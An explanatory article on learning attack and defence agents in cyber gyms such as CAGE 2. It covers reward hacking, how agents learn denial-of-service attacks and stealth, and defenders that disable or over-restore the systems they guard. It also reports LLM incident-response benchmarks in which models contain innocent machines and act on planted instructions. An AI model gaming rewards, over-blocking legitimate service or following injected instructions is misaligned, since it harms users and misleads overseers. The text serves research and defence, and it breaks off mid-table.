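# Escalation between learning attack and defence agents, and how their rewards can bring down the system they contest

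## Attack agents, defence agents and the rewards that train them

An attack agent is a program that chooses its own actions to break into or disrupt a target system and learns from feedback to do this better. A defence agent also chooses its own actions and learns from feedback, but its goal is to protect the system. Security researchers call them red and blue agents, after the teams in military exercises. For a long time people did both jobs by hand or wrote fixed rules for software to follow. Research groups now build agents that learn, and increasingly train the two kinds against each other, so that each has something new to adapt to when the other improves.

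Attack and defence agents can damage the system they are fighting over. An attack agent may learn that taking a service offline is the quickest way to a high score, and a defence agent may learn to shut down the same service to keep the attacker out. Either way, users lose the service. What the agents do depends heavily on what earns them points, so this section starts with how they are scored.

### Policy, reward and return

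At each step, an agent receives an observation (such as which machines look infected), picks an action, and gets back a single number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Rewards can be rare or frequent. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) contrasts one win-or-loss reward at the end of a game with the "distance from goal" reward that a walking robot might get as it moves.

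The agent learns to maximise the total over a whole run, and this total is the return. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, write it for a network defender as

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode (one complete run from a fixed starting state), and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10 that falls fifty steps from now counts as about 6, because $0.99^{50}$ is roughly 0.6. A lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted. Exploits and detections succeed partly by chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

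Reinforcement learning improves the return by trial and error. The policy starts out close to random. It plays a batch of episodes, and the learning algorithm checks which actions led to a better return than expected in the situation where the agent took them. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more probable before the next batch. Le and Stadler ran 400 such rounds, each with 100 episodes of 100 steps, for a total of four million steps per training run. The agent sees no examples of good defence. The reward is its only feedback, so a harm that leaves the reward unchanged has no effect on what the agent learns.

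### A cyber gym: CAGE 2

Four million steps of trial and error would wreck a working network, because most of the early steps are mistakes. Each episode must also start from a known state, and Oesch and colleagues note that resetting a real network thousands or millions of times would take far too long. Researchers therefore train these agents in a cyber gym, a simulated network with an attacker, a defender and a score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London trace the format to an open OpenAI framework for building simple simulated training environments.

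The best-known example is CAGE 2, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge. It comes from the CAGE working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research arrangement between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group's *Call for Submissions* (2022) invited researchers to enter defence agents between April and July, and the gym has been a standard benchmark since.

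CAGE 2 simulates the network of a factory. It has 13 hosts (machines on the network) in three subnets, with firewalls between them:

- the user subnet, with five ordinary workstations;
- the enterprise subnet, with three servers and the machine the defender works from;
- the operational subnet, with three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), from the Australian defence research agency behind the challenge, describes how an episode goes. The attack agent starts with administrator access on one workstation, User 0, and the defence agent can never evict it from there. To get further, the attack agent has to find the hosts on a subnet, identify the services a host runs, exploit a flaw in one of those services, and raise its access to administrator level. It repeats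 these steps from the user subnet to the enterprise subnet and on to the operational server, where its last action is to disrupt the service.

The defence agent picks one of 145 actions at each step, most of which apply one type of action to a particular host. It can *analyse* a host to look for an intruder. It can place a *decoy*, a fake service that takes the defender one step to set up and in most cases wastes at least two of the attacker's. It can *remove* an intruder that has only ordinary user access. Once the attacker has administrator access, the defender must *restore* the host, which resets it to a clean state and interrupts whatever it was running. Le and Stadler add that a restore wipes any decoys on that host. Since the attacker's escalation from user to administrator access never fails, the defender often has only a brief chance to use *remove* before it has to use the more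 disruptive *restore*.

The original attackers follow fixed scripts. One, B-line, knows the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Another, Meander, works through each subnet host by host. A third does nothing, to test whether the defence agent leaves a healthy network alone. Almost every agent in the competition got a perfect score on that test. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) later released MiniCAGE, a faster version in which the attacker can also learn, in *CybORG++*.

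CAGE 2 is much simpler than a real network. For example, real attackers do not take turns. But its scoring is published, so readers can see how a particular set of reward values affects the agents' behaviour.

### What the score makes the defender do

The standard reward for the defence agent contains only penalties. The best possible total is zero.

| Event | Reward | How often it counts |
|---|---|---|
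| Attacker has administrator access on a workstation or operational host (User 0 excepted) | −0.1 | every step, for each host |
| Attacker has administrator access on an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 | every step, for each server |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 | every step on which this happens |
| Defender restores any host | −1 | every restore |

If the attacker held every host it could and disrupted the operational server, the defender would lose 14.7 points per step, 10 of them for the disruption.

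Suppose the attacker has taken a workstation. The defender loses 0.1 points per step if it does nothing and 1 point if it restores the machine, so on these two numbers a restore is worthwhile only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps. On an enterprise server, the defender loses 1 point per step by doing nothing, so a restore is worthwhile if it keeps the attacker out for more than one step. On the operational server during a disruption, it loses 11 points per step by doing nothing (10 for the disruption and 1 for the attacker's access), so a restore is worthwhile even if the attacker returns almost immediately. An agent that follows this arithmetic will tend to give up workstations and restore servers.

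Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found roughly that. They trained defence agents on the standard reward against the B-line attacker and counted the actions. In an episode of 100 steps the agents restored a host about 86 times. Some 57 of those restores fell on enterprise hosts, 12 on the operational server and only 16 on workstations. Bates and colleagues argue that the reward itself creates this bias, and that it is a bad one, because the attacker has to pass through the workstations to reach anything that matters. In principle the return should take care of this, since it includes the later cost of letting the attacker through. In practice the agents did not learn it well. (With sparse rewards, which mark only a few goal states, the pattern was different.)

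A defender can score well on the standard reward without restoring on nearly every step. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained averaged about −99 per episode on the standard score, mostly because of restores. Kiely and colleagues report that the best competition entry against the same attacker averaged between −11.8 and −11.0. Each restore deducts a full point and no action adds points, so that entry cannot have averaged more than about eleven restores per episode. It relied on decoys instead. Emerson and colleagues did find bugs in the original gym, including exploits that failed to trigger the penalty reliably. But they also ran six pairs of attackers and defenders in both versions and got nearly identical rewards, so bugs are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Learning agents seem to settle on constant restoring when they have not found a better strategy, and the reward's penalties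 make that easy to do.

The defender loses 1 point for each restore, whether the machine is a spare workstation or the server that keeps the factory running. Restoring the operational server on every step of a 100-step episode would lose 100 points, while letting the attacker disrupt it for ten steps would lose 110. Constant restoring therefore scores better, even though the factory might get very little use of its server.

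### Zero-sum and general-sum contests

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. In a general-sum game the total depends on what happens, and both sides can lose together. Two players in a zero-sum game never have a shared reason to hold back from escalating, because no outcome is better for both of them than another. A general-sum game may have such an outcome, but the players may still fail to reach it.

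CAGE 2 looks zero-sum at first. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a score that rewards the attacker and penalises the defender for the same compromised hosts. The price of a restore, though, appears in their account only as a cost to the defender, and that is enough to break the symmetry. Say the attacker holds a workstation with five steps left to play:

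- If the defender leaves it alone, the defender loses 0.5 and the attacker gains 0.5. The total is 0.
- If the defender restores the host and the attacker stays out, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains nothing. The total is −1.

Both sides do worse in the second case. A designer can make the game zero-sum again by giving the attack agent a point for every restore, but the agent then has a reason to provoke restores even when they bring it no closer to the server.

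So far this leaves out the people who use the network. They care about availability, the share of time, or of requests, for which legitimate users get the service. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, include these users in their model of the gym. Each machine has a service state, which is 1 when clients can reach it and 0 when they cannot, and the machine's availability is the average of that state over an episode. In their equations, only the attacker's disruption changes this state from 1 to 0. They also describe a restore as temporarily disrupting the service. Someone on the factory floor would experience this as the same kind of outage, but it affects the score only through the fixed penalty for the action.

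Suppose a designer makes the agents' rewards strictly zero-sum. When the attacker disrupts the factory's server, it gets +10 and the defender gets −10. The factory also loses production, but neither reward includes that loss. In a quiet episode, the rewards still sum to zero, and the factory loses nothing. Counting the factory's loss gives the two episodes different totals, so the contest is general-sum even though the agents' rewards are zero-sum.

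Although harm to bystanders does not formally change a game between two players, the defence agent acts for the users, so their loss belongs in its payoff. Hammar and colleagues, for example, have their defender weigh service to clients against the harm from intrusion. Many attackers also need the system to stay up. An intruder who is copying data, or quietly using someone else's machines, loses access when those machines go down. The exception is the saboteur, who wants the outage for its own sake, and for whom a zero-sum score may be roughly accurate.

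Gym designers have started to account for users. Defenders in *CAGE Challenge 4*, a later challenge in the series, have instructions to maintain access to public services and, where possible, prevent disruption to day-to-day operations. How much weight this should get depends on the organisation. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a company handling card payments would put confidentiality first, while a site like Wikipedia would put availability first, even if that meant leaving an attacker in place for a while. They would let each organisation set the weights in the reward.

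### Learning in training and learning during a task

The agents in CAGE 2 are small. The networks that Bates and colleagues trained have two hidden layers of 64 units each and choose from a fixed menu of actions. Agents built on large language models now do the same kind of work on real software. They read code, write and run their own commands, and read the output. "Self-optimising" therefore covers two processes. In training, rewards change the network's weights between episodes, usually in a simulation. In adaptation within a task, the weights stay fixed, but the agent reads an error message, drops the approach that failed and tries another, guided by its instructions instead of a numerical reward. Developers can test a trained policy before they release it, but adaptation within a task happens on the live system, so a new tactic may run before anyone has reviewed it.

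## How a reward-maximising attacker arrives at denial of service

Denial of service means that legitimate users lose a service because of overload, a crash or blocked access, whether or not anyone intended it. An attack agent can arrive at it in three ways. It may earn points for the outage itself. It may overload the target as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Or it may cause an outage because that helps it reach another goal, for example by keeping the defenders busy while it steals data. Only the first way requires outages to be included in the reward, so a designer who checks what earns points can miss the other two.

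### When the outage earns points

Some simulators reward outages openly. If the attacker's score in CAGE 2 mirrors the defender's penalties, most of the points it can earn come from disrupting the operational server. In C-CyberBattleSim, an attack simulator that Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment presented in 2025, the user picks the attacker's goal. With the goal "control", the agent earns points for taking over machines. With "discovery", it earns them for mapping the network and copying out data. With "disruption", it has to disable as much of the network as possible, and the episode ends when it has taken down every machine that it can reach and stop. C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* gives the general formula:

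$$R(o,a) = \sum_j w^B_j B_j(o,a) - \sum_k w^P_k P_k(o,a)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is the action it takes. The $B$ terms are bonuses, such as one for disrupted machines, and the $P$ terms are penalties, such as one for an action that a firewall blocks. Each term has a weight $w$. A user can switch the same agent from theft to sabotage by changing the goal and its weights.

An agent that causes outages in that simulator is doing what its user asked for. A mixed reward is harder to get right. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Stealing a company's data earns 10 points, takes 20 actions and succeeds with probability 0.3. Each action costs 0.1. The expected return is

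$$0.3 \times 10 - 20 \times 0.1 = 1.0$$

The agent can also take the company's website offline with a single action. This works with probability 0.9 and earns 0.5 points per step for 20 steps:

$$0.9 \times 20 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 8.9$$

The attacker earns more from causing an outage than from theft, even though the designer may well think of theft as the main goal because its reward of 10 is by far the largest. The reward for an outage is smaller, but the attacker can collect it repeatedly and is much more likely to succeed. Getting better at theft would not change the ranking, because even an agent that stole the data every time would end up with only 8 points.

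Discounting makes theft even less attractive, because the reward for theft comes at the end, while the rewards for the outage start immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, theft has an expected return of about −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing, while the outage still has an expected return of nearly 4.

Episode length also affects what an agent learns. Drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that an agent cannot learn about consequences that fall after the episode ends, and that this biases it towards short-term wins. Some real intruders sit in a network for months or years before they act, which an agent with only 20 steps cannot learn to do.

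### WENDIGO, an agent rewarded for slow responses

*WENDIGO* (McFadden, Maugeri and colleagues, 2024) built an agent whose only aim was to slow down a web server. The server answered requests in GraphQL, a language for fetching data over the web used by companies such as Meta, GitHub and PayPal. A program can request many related pieces of data in a single GraphQL query, which saves traffic but can also give the server a great deal of work. An attacker may therefore need only a handful of requests to overload the server, rather than the usual flood.

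At each step the agent adds something to its current query or removes something from it, then sends the query. Its reward is the number of seconds the server takes to answer. Rejections come back almost immediately, so they earn almost no reward, and an action that leaves the query unchanged earns zero. The agent has information about which data the application offers, but it has to learn what makes a query slow to answer.

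For safety, McFadden and colleagues ran the tests on a deliberately vulnerable practice application inside a container (a sealed-off software environment). With no protection, an existing testing tool called EvoMaster found queries that took up to 24 seconds. The agent found a slower query after 144 steps, and by step 350 it had one that kept the server busy for about 1,650 seconds, or 27 minutes.

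They then used this query in a simulated attack while an ordinary user sent simple requests to the same server. Those requests normally took about 0.008 seconds but averaged 456 seconds during the attack, which needed only two queries in an hour.

Limits on query depth and size slowed the agent but did not stop it. It now needed 650 steps to overtake EvoMaster. Its slowest query took 208 seconds, partly because the application had accumulated records during training. In the simulated attack, the same query took about 20 seconds on average, and the attacker sent it 178 times in an hour. The ordinary user still waited 5.5 seconds per request, about 700 times longer than usual.

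Each result comes from a single training run on a target that is very easy to attack. EvoMaster is also a weak comparison, because it is a general bug-finder not designed to look for slow queries. The experiment does show that an agent given a simple reward can learn a working attack in a few hundred steps. It is less informative about real services, although in a 2022 survey that McFadden and colleagues cite, only 26.7% of respondents limited the depth of GraphQL queries and even fewer used timeouts.

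An attacker rewarded for delay would also learn more slowly as it improved if it trained on a live target, because it would get less feedback per hour. WENDIGO updates its policy after every 128 steps. At the ordinary user's normal speed, 128 queries would take about a second, but at 1,650 seconds each, they would take almost two and a half days.

The return does not reflect how long each step takes, because the algorithm counts steps rather than elapsed time. Hicks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally assumes every step takes the same amount of real time. If WENDIGO's designers had measured reward per hour, slow queries would have had almost no advantage, because an hour of waiting earns about 3,600 points whether the agent makes two queries or two thousand.

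### Outages as a by-product of heavy activity

In both of WENDIGO's training runs, the server eventually ran out of memory and the container shut down, so the environment had to restart. The agent earned no extra reward for the crash. It was rewarded for long response times, which it got by sending heavier queries, and the crash was a side effect of those queries.

An agent can cause an outage in the same way when its reward has nothing to do with availability. In the theft example, suppose the agent can replace its 20 careful actions with 5 heavy ones, perhaps by scanning many machines at once. In one episode out of five, the traffic crashes the server and the theft fails. The expected return is

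$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 10 - 5 \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

That is almost twice the return of the careful approach. The heavy approach returns more until the chance of a crash reaches 50%. A crash lowers the agent's reward because the agent loses the data it was after. But the reward doesn't include the company's lost business, so the agent takes far more risk with the server than the company would.

Simulators can hide this problem. In Hammar and colleagues' model of CAGE 2, scanning and exploiting never overload anything, so an agent trained there cannot learn that heavy scanning may bring down a fragile server.

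In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and judged that 27 of them tested their agents in environments that were partly or wholly too simple. An attack agent that never causes an accidental outage in such an environment could still cause one on a real network.

### Outages as a means to another goal

Now remove the payment for the outage from the theft example, and suppose that the agent can knock out the defenders' monitoring. While the defenders are blind, theft succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The outage takes one extra action:

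$$0.6 \times 10 - 21 \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

Theft alone is worth 1.0, so the agent still causes the outage even though it gets no reward for it. It would do so for a far smaller advantage, because an action that lowers its reward by 0.1 is worthwhile once it raises the chance of a 10-point theft by more than one percentage point. Removing the reward for outages is therefore not enough to prevent them, although a large enough penalty would make causing an outage worth less than avoiding one.

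An agent may even give up points to block a service. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes an attack agent that jams the wireless channel between a controller and the physical system it steers, but never touches the system itself. The agent's reward is based on a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its stable state. The agent earns points when this value rises and a bonus if the system crashes, but loses points for jamming. This penalty gives the agent a reason to jam rarely and pick the moments that do the most harm, which could also make the attack harder to notice.

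*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) tests outages as a diversion by giving the attacker in CAGE 2 two new abilities. The attacker can flood a machine's network services for any length of time, but it cannot scan or break into that machine during the flood because the traffic uses up the bandwidth. It can also use a quiet exploit, which the defender's monitoring detects only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal one.

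Potteiger and colleagues built the attacker's reward from a behaviour tree, a structure that breaks a task into ordered stages and tracks which stage the agent has reached. When flooding is available, the agent first earns points for flooding machines until it has flooded at least 3 of the 13, a stage meant to distract the defender. It then earns points for moving from the user subnet to an enterprise server, from there to the operational server, and finally for disrupting that server and keeping it disrupted. The attacker is therefore rewarded for two kinds of outage, one as a diversion and one as its final goal.

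Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against two strong defence agents. CardiffUni won the original CAGE 2 competition, and KEEP is a more recent agent that can handle different network layouts. For comparison, they trained other attackers on CAGE 2's standard score, which gives no points for flooding. The table shows the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

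| Attacker's new abilities | CardiffUni, standard reward | CardiffUni, tree reward | KEEP, standard reward | KEEP, tree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Quiet exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

The original scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, scored zero against both defenders. With the tree reward, flooding took the attacker against KEEP from never disrupting the server to disrupting it on 43% of steps, but it made the attacker against CardiffUni slightly worse. Attackers that already had the quiet exploit also did a little worse once they could flood. One likely reason is that the tree requires flooding first, which takes steps the agent could have used to get closer to the server.

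The attackers trained on the standard reward are a better test of whether an agent discovers the diversion by itself. They barely improved when flooding was their only new ability. With both abilities, they reached 24% against CardiffUni, compared with 7% for the quiet exploit alone, so flooding may have helped there. The evidence is thin, because Potteiger and colleagues kept the best of four training runs in each case and do not report how often the trained attackers flooded anything. A diversion can clearly help the attacker when the designer writes it into the reward, but it is still unclear how often an attacker would discover it unaided.

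After more training against the new attackers, the defender, KEEP, also learned to keep them off the operational server completely in both scenarios with flooding. When they had only the quiet exploit, it held them to 8% of steps. But its reward has no penalty for a flooded machine, so it loses no points if the attacker floods three workstations and the people who use them cannot work.

### When an outage does not pay

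An outage can also hurt an attacker that needs the system to stay up. In the theft example, an agent that crashes the database it wants to copy loses 0.1 points and gives up a plan worth 1.0, so a diversion only makes sense on machines the attacker does not need. Potteiger and colleagues' tree requires floods on three machines, which leaves ten others to work through, and the attacker can switch a flood off.

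Losing access also reduces the attacker's reward. Under the mirrored CAGE 2 score, an attacker with administrator access to an enterprise server earns a point per step, so with 50 steps left, that access is worth up to 50 points. If an outage prompts the defender to restore the server, the attacker stops earning these points and has to break in again. WENDIGO had a similar reason to keep its target running, because it could keep earning reward from a slow server but not from a crashed one.

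Finally, people notice outages. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) builds this into the reward of an agent that attacks a simulated industrial plant by changing valve positions and pump speeds:

$$R = w_{\text{disrupt}} \times \text{Disruption} - w_{\text{detect}} \times \text{DetectionScore}$$

Disruption measures how far the plant has moved from its normal settings and safety limits. The two weights set how much damage counts in the reward compared with staying hidden. The designers adjust them until the agent chooses attacks in several stages over crude disruption, such as a sudden outage, that a defender would spot easily. The agent is still dangerous, because it earns reward for quietly pushing the plant towards an unsafe state.

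Whether an attacker gains from causing an outage depends largely on whether the outage distracts the defenders or alerts them. In the theft example, knocking out the monitoring raised the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.6. If the same outage instead brought in an emergency team and the chance fell to 0.1, the expected return would be −1.1, and the agent would do better to leave the monitoring alone. Potteiger and colleagues' results suggest that the effect varies between defenders, since the same flooding stage helped against KEEP but not against CardiffUni.

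Most of these deterrents also stop applying once the attacker has copied the data and has no further use for the machine, because it then loses very little from a crash. If its reward includes even a small bonus for outages, it would then favour taking the system down as it leaves.

### How reward hacking can make an attacker weaker

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. For example, an agent might take a website offline because the designer set the reward for outages too high. Reward hacking can also leave an attacker stuck on something trivial.

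An attack agent gets very little feedback during a long attack if it earns points only for reaching the final goal. Designers therefore add bonuses for intermediate steps, such as issuing a valid command or stealing a password. Bates and colleagues found that such dense rewards make exploration easier for defence agents but can push them towards worse and sometimes riskier behaviour, and attack agents face the same problem.

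Take another invented example. An agent can issue 50 commands per episode. Each valid command earns 0.2 points, and breaking into the main server earns 8. A port scan, which checks what services a machine is running, almost always counts as valid, so 50 port scans earn 10 points. Real attempts to break in go wrong more often. If half of those commands are valid and the agent reaches the server in 5% of episodes, its expected return is

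$$25 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 8 = 5.4$$

The agent therefore learns to scan the same ports over and over. Breaking in would be the better choice only if it succeeded in more than 62.5% of episodes, and an agent that only scans never practises breaking in.

A one-off bonus can instead make an agent stop early. Suppose it has just earned 3 points for stealing a set of passwords. Using them to get into the server would take 10 more commands, this time with a penalty of 0.1 points each, and would work 5% of the time. The agent would lose 1 point to gain 0.4 on average, so it scores higher by stopping. Attack agents built on small language models have shown both problems, and made further progress only after their designers reduced the bonuses.

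Average reward is a poor measure of an attacker's skill in these cases. The agent that only scans scores 10, while the agent that sometimes gets into the server scores 5.4. Hicks and colleagues recommend that researchers also look at what happens on the network, including which machines come under attack and how. They also suggest rewarding only a few realistic goals where possible.

An attack agent may therefore cause no outages in a simulator only because it is stuck on port scans and never gets far enough to take down a server. If its designer corrects the bonuses, the agent may start to get through, and its earlier record can't be used to predict whether it will then cause outages.

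## How a defence agent can disable the system it protects

A defence agent that loses points only for compromised machines can get a perfect score by switching every machine off, because an attacker cannot break into a machine that is off. This is a self-inflicted denial of service. Isolating a host from the network or repeatedly resetting it has much the same effect on the people who need it.

If a defence agent loses 1 point per step for each compromised host and nothing else affects its reward, it can get the best possible return, 0, by shutting down every host on the first step. A defender that keeps the network running and stops most attacks still loses a few points, so training pushes the agent towards the shutdown.

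The designers of the CAGE 2 cyber gym gave the attacker a permanent foothold "to prevent trivial defence strategies", as Foley and colleagues explain. Without it, a defender could presumably end the attack by restoring one machine at the start.

Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (2024), met the problem in a simulated convoy of military trucks. Their defence agents can block messages, isolate parts of a truck's electronics or cut the power to them. One of the first things all the agents learned was "pre-blocking", which meant disabling or blocking a module before the attack had started. The attack then never worked, so the other agents had nothing to respond to and learned to do nothing. Cheah and colleagues accept that this is a valid policy, since it does stop the attack. (A language model can go wrong in a similar way and learn to refuse everything, if its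 training penalises only harmful answers.)

### When a restore pays

Defenders usually have to act on alerts, and some alerts are false. Take a server where a restore costs 1 point. If an alert is right and the agent does nothing, the intruder stays for three steps and costs 1 point per step. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is right. A restore costs 1 either way, and doing nothing costs $3p$ on average, so restoring pays when

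$$3p > 1, \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The agent should therefore restore the server even if most of its alerts are false, as long as more than a third are right. This assumes that restoring the server removes the intruder at once and that the intruder doesn't come back.

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, proved that a threshold rule is also optimal in a more realistic model. A controller monitors one copy of a web service and uses alerts to update its belief, the probability that an attacker has taken that copy. It receives a penalty of 1 for recovering the copy, and a fixed penalty, set by the designer at 1 or more, for each step it leaves a compromised copy alone. Under fairly mild conditions (for example, serious alerts must become more likely during an intrusion), the best policy is to recover the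 copy once the belief reaches a threshold. This threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery gets closer, because waiting then risks a smaller total penalty.

The threshold for restoring a machine falls as the damage from an intrusion rises. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 11 points for each step that the operational server is disrupted, or 33 points over three steps, while it still loses 1 point for a restore. The threshold therefore drops to about 3%. An agent that follows this arithmetic should restore the factory's most important server even when 31 out of every 32 alerts about it are false.

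### What false alerts cost the users

If the first server gets 30 alerts a day, 12 real and 18 false, the agent loses 30 points by restoring it every time and 36 by ignoring every alert, so it restores the server each time. If each restore takes the server offline for ten minutes, users lose five hours of service a day, three of them because of false alarms. The agent's reward does not depend on how long a restore takes.

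The agent decides differently if it is also penalised for lost service. If ten minutes offline adds a penalty of 1 point, each restore loses the agent 2 points in total, and the threshold for restoring rises to two thirds. Restoring after every alert would now lose it 60 points, so it ignores the alerts and the server stays up. Users get back their five hours of service, but 12 intruders a day each get three steps on the server. If the penalty for ten minutes offline is 2 points or more, the agent gains nothing from a restore even when it is certain that the alert is right.

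Adding a penalty for lost service to the reward also makes better evidence more valuable, because each false restore that the agent avoids by checking first now saves 2 points instead of 1.

The length of a recovery also matters. In *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (2019), the defender recovers a machine only if that avoids losses larger than the recovery's cost. The calculation treats the service as lost until the machine is clean, patched and back on the network. By this calculation, a three-step recovery would save nothing in the example above, because the intruder would have left after three steps anyway.

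Some early designs for learning defenders already penalised this kind of harm. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), from a NATO research group, describes an agent whose reward counts "cry wolf" messages, which are requests for help with attacks that never happened. The same reward barely penalises a demanding action when the system is idle, but penalises even a small one when the system is close to capacity. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) bases the defender's reward on how many machines can no longer reach the critical server and how many the attacker has newly compromised. CAGE 2's reward is cruder than either, since it deducts a flat 1 point for each restore.

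Restores also do less harm if the service runs on several copies, as in Hammar and Stadler's system, because users can still reach it while one copy recovers. To tolerate $f$ failed or compromised copies while $k$ others recover, the system needs at least $2f + 1 + k$ copies, or four if both numbers are 1. This works only if the controllers never recover too many copies at once. Hammar and Stadler enforce that limit in the software around the controllers rather than in the cost function, much as an action mask removes an agent's forbidden choices.

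### Provoking the defender

If a defence agent takes machines offline when it detects signs of attack, an attacker can cause an outage by faking those signs, even without the access needed to shut the machines down directly.

A zero-sum score that penalises the defender for recoveries gives the attacker a reason to provoke them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses such a score, a weighted sum of how long intrusions last and how often the defender recovers machines. In that model, the attacker's actions also affect what the defender observes, so the attacker has some control over what the defender believes.

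If an attacker adds six fake alerts a day to the existing 12 real and 18 false ones, the share of real alerts falls to one third. With no penalty for lost service, a defender that tracks its alerts' accuracy would stop restoring at about that point, making it easier for an attacker to get in. A defender with a fixed policy might keep restoring, which helps an attacker whose aim is sabotage.

With the points that CAGE 2 assigns to its operational server, the attacker could even keep the server offline all day. It takes 144 ten-minute restores to fill a day, so the attacker would need 114 extra fake alerts. About 8% of the alerts would still be real, well above the 3% threshold, so restoring the server every time would still be the better choice under the agent's reward.

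Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, built an attacker of this general kind in FARLAND, their framework for training network defenders. Their "deceptive" red agent tries either to make the defence agent perform worse or to get it to take specific actions. It works out which observations would mislead the defender most, then uses machines it has already compromised to create activity likely to produce them, such as file transfers that look like an ordinary user's. It can also make real users' actions fail, which gives the defender more misleading evidence. It doesn't alter the defender's logs, which encryption can protect.

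One experiment tested deception in a network of ten machines, where the attacker wanted to steal sensitive data. The defence agent could isolate a machine or move it into a decoy network. Against an ordinary attacker, some of the defence agents learned to trap it among the decoys. Once the attacker mixed in activity that looked normal, it stole the real data most of the time, and the defence agent never learned a suitable policy. The experiment demonstrated the first aim, making the defender worse, but not a provoked outage, which the reward would have discouraged by penalising needless isolation.

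In a vehicle, a defence agent's response could itself be dangerous. Cheah and colleagues warn that a defence system could cause a denial of service by filtering out engine control messages. They add that an emergency brake signal is always an anomaly but may not be malicious. A defender that has learned to block anything unusual could therefore block the brakes in an emergency. An attacker who forged a few suspicious engine messages might also get the defender to block genuine ones.

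Language models that respond to security incidents overreact even with little provocation. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time against a simulated attack that begins with a phishing email and ends in data theft. The models could search logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset user accounts. Each model ran 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average reward |
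|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 2.37 |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained innocent machines, domains or accounts too. The model that checked most often looked at trusted evidence about the target before about 54% of its containment actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes and got the lowest reward. The score also includes points for identifying the attack, so containment may not explain the whole ranking, but the reward does favour action. A correct containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and a missed one loses nothing. Ignoring the small penalty per step, acting raises the expected score whenever the model is more than one third sure, the same threshold as in the restore example. The penalty for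 wrong containments is also capped, so further mistakes beyond the cap lose no points. Barnes chose to penalise mistakes because otherwise the best policy would be to "spray containment actions indiscriminately", and acknowledges that the cap lets a model that tries everything score well.

The episodes also contained planted instructions. Models acted most often on the ones written to fit the situation, at rates of 15% to 25%. Barnes found that a model's resistance to planted instructions had little to do with how well it held back from wrong containments, so deception probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

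*StateFence* (2026) describes how planted evidence can also have the opposite effect, with misleading logs, tickets and summaries leading a language-model defender to downgrade a serious incident or respond too late. Newer models still depend heavily on alerts. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models investigated ten compromised cloud machines. They reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled with intrusions that raised no alerts, and no model fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. This reliance probably makes them easier to steer with false alerts. The benchmark did not measure whether services stayed up.

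### Patching under attack

A defender can also break a service while trying to fix it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured this in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other's. Each team had an attack agent and a defence agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defence agent could log in to its team's machine with full control, while the attack agent started with only the opponent's network address.

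A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing files from the other machine and up to 200 for keeping its own services available. The platform checked availability throughout the match. The agents' instructions prohibited denial of service and system destruction. Each of the 23 matches gave one result per team, for a total of 46.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
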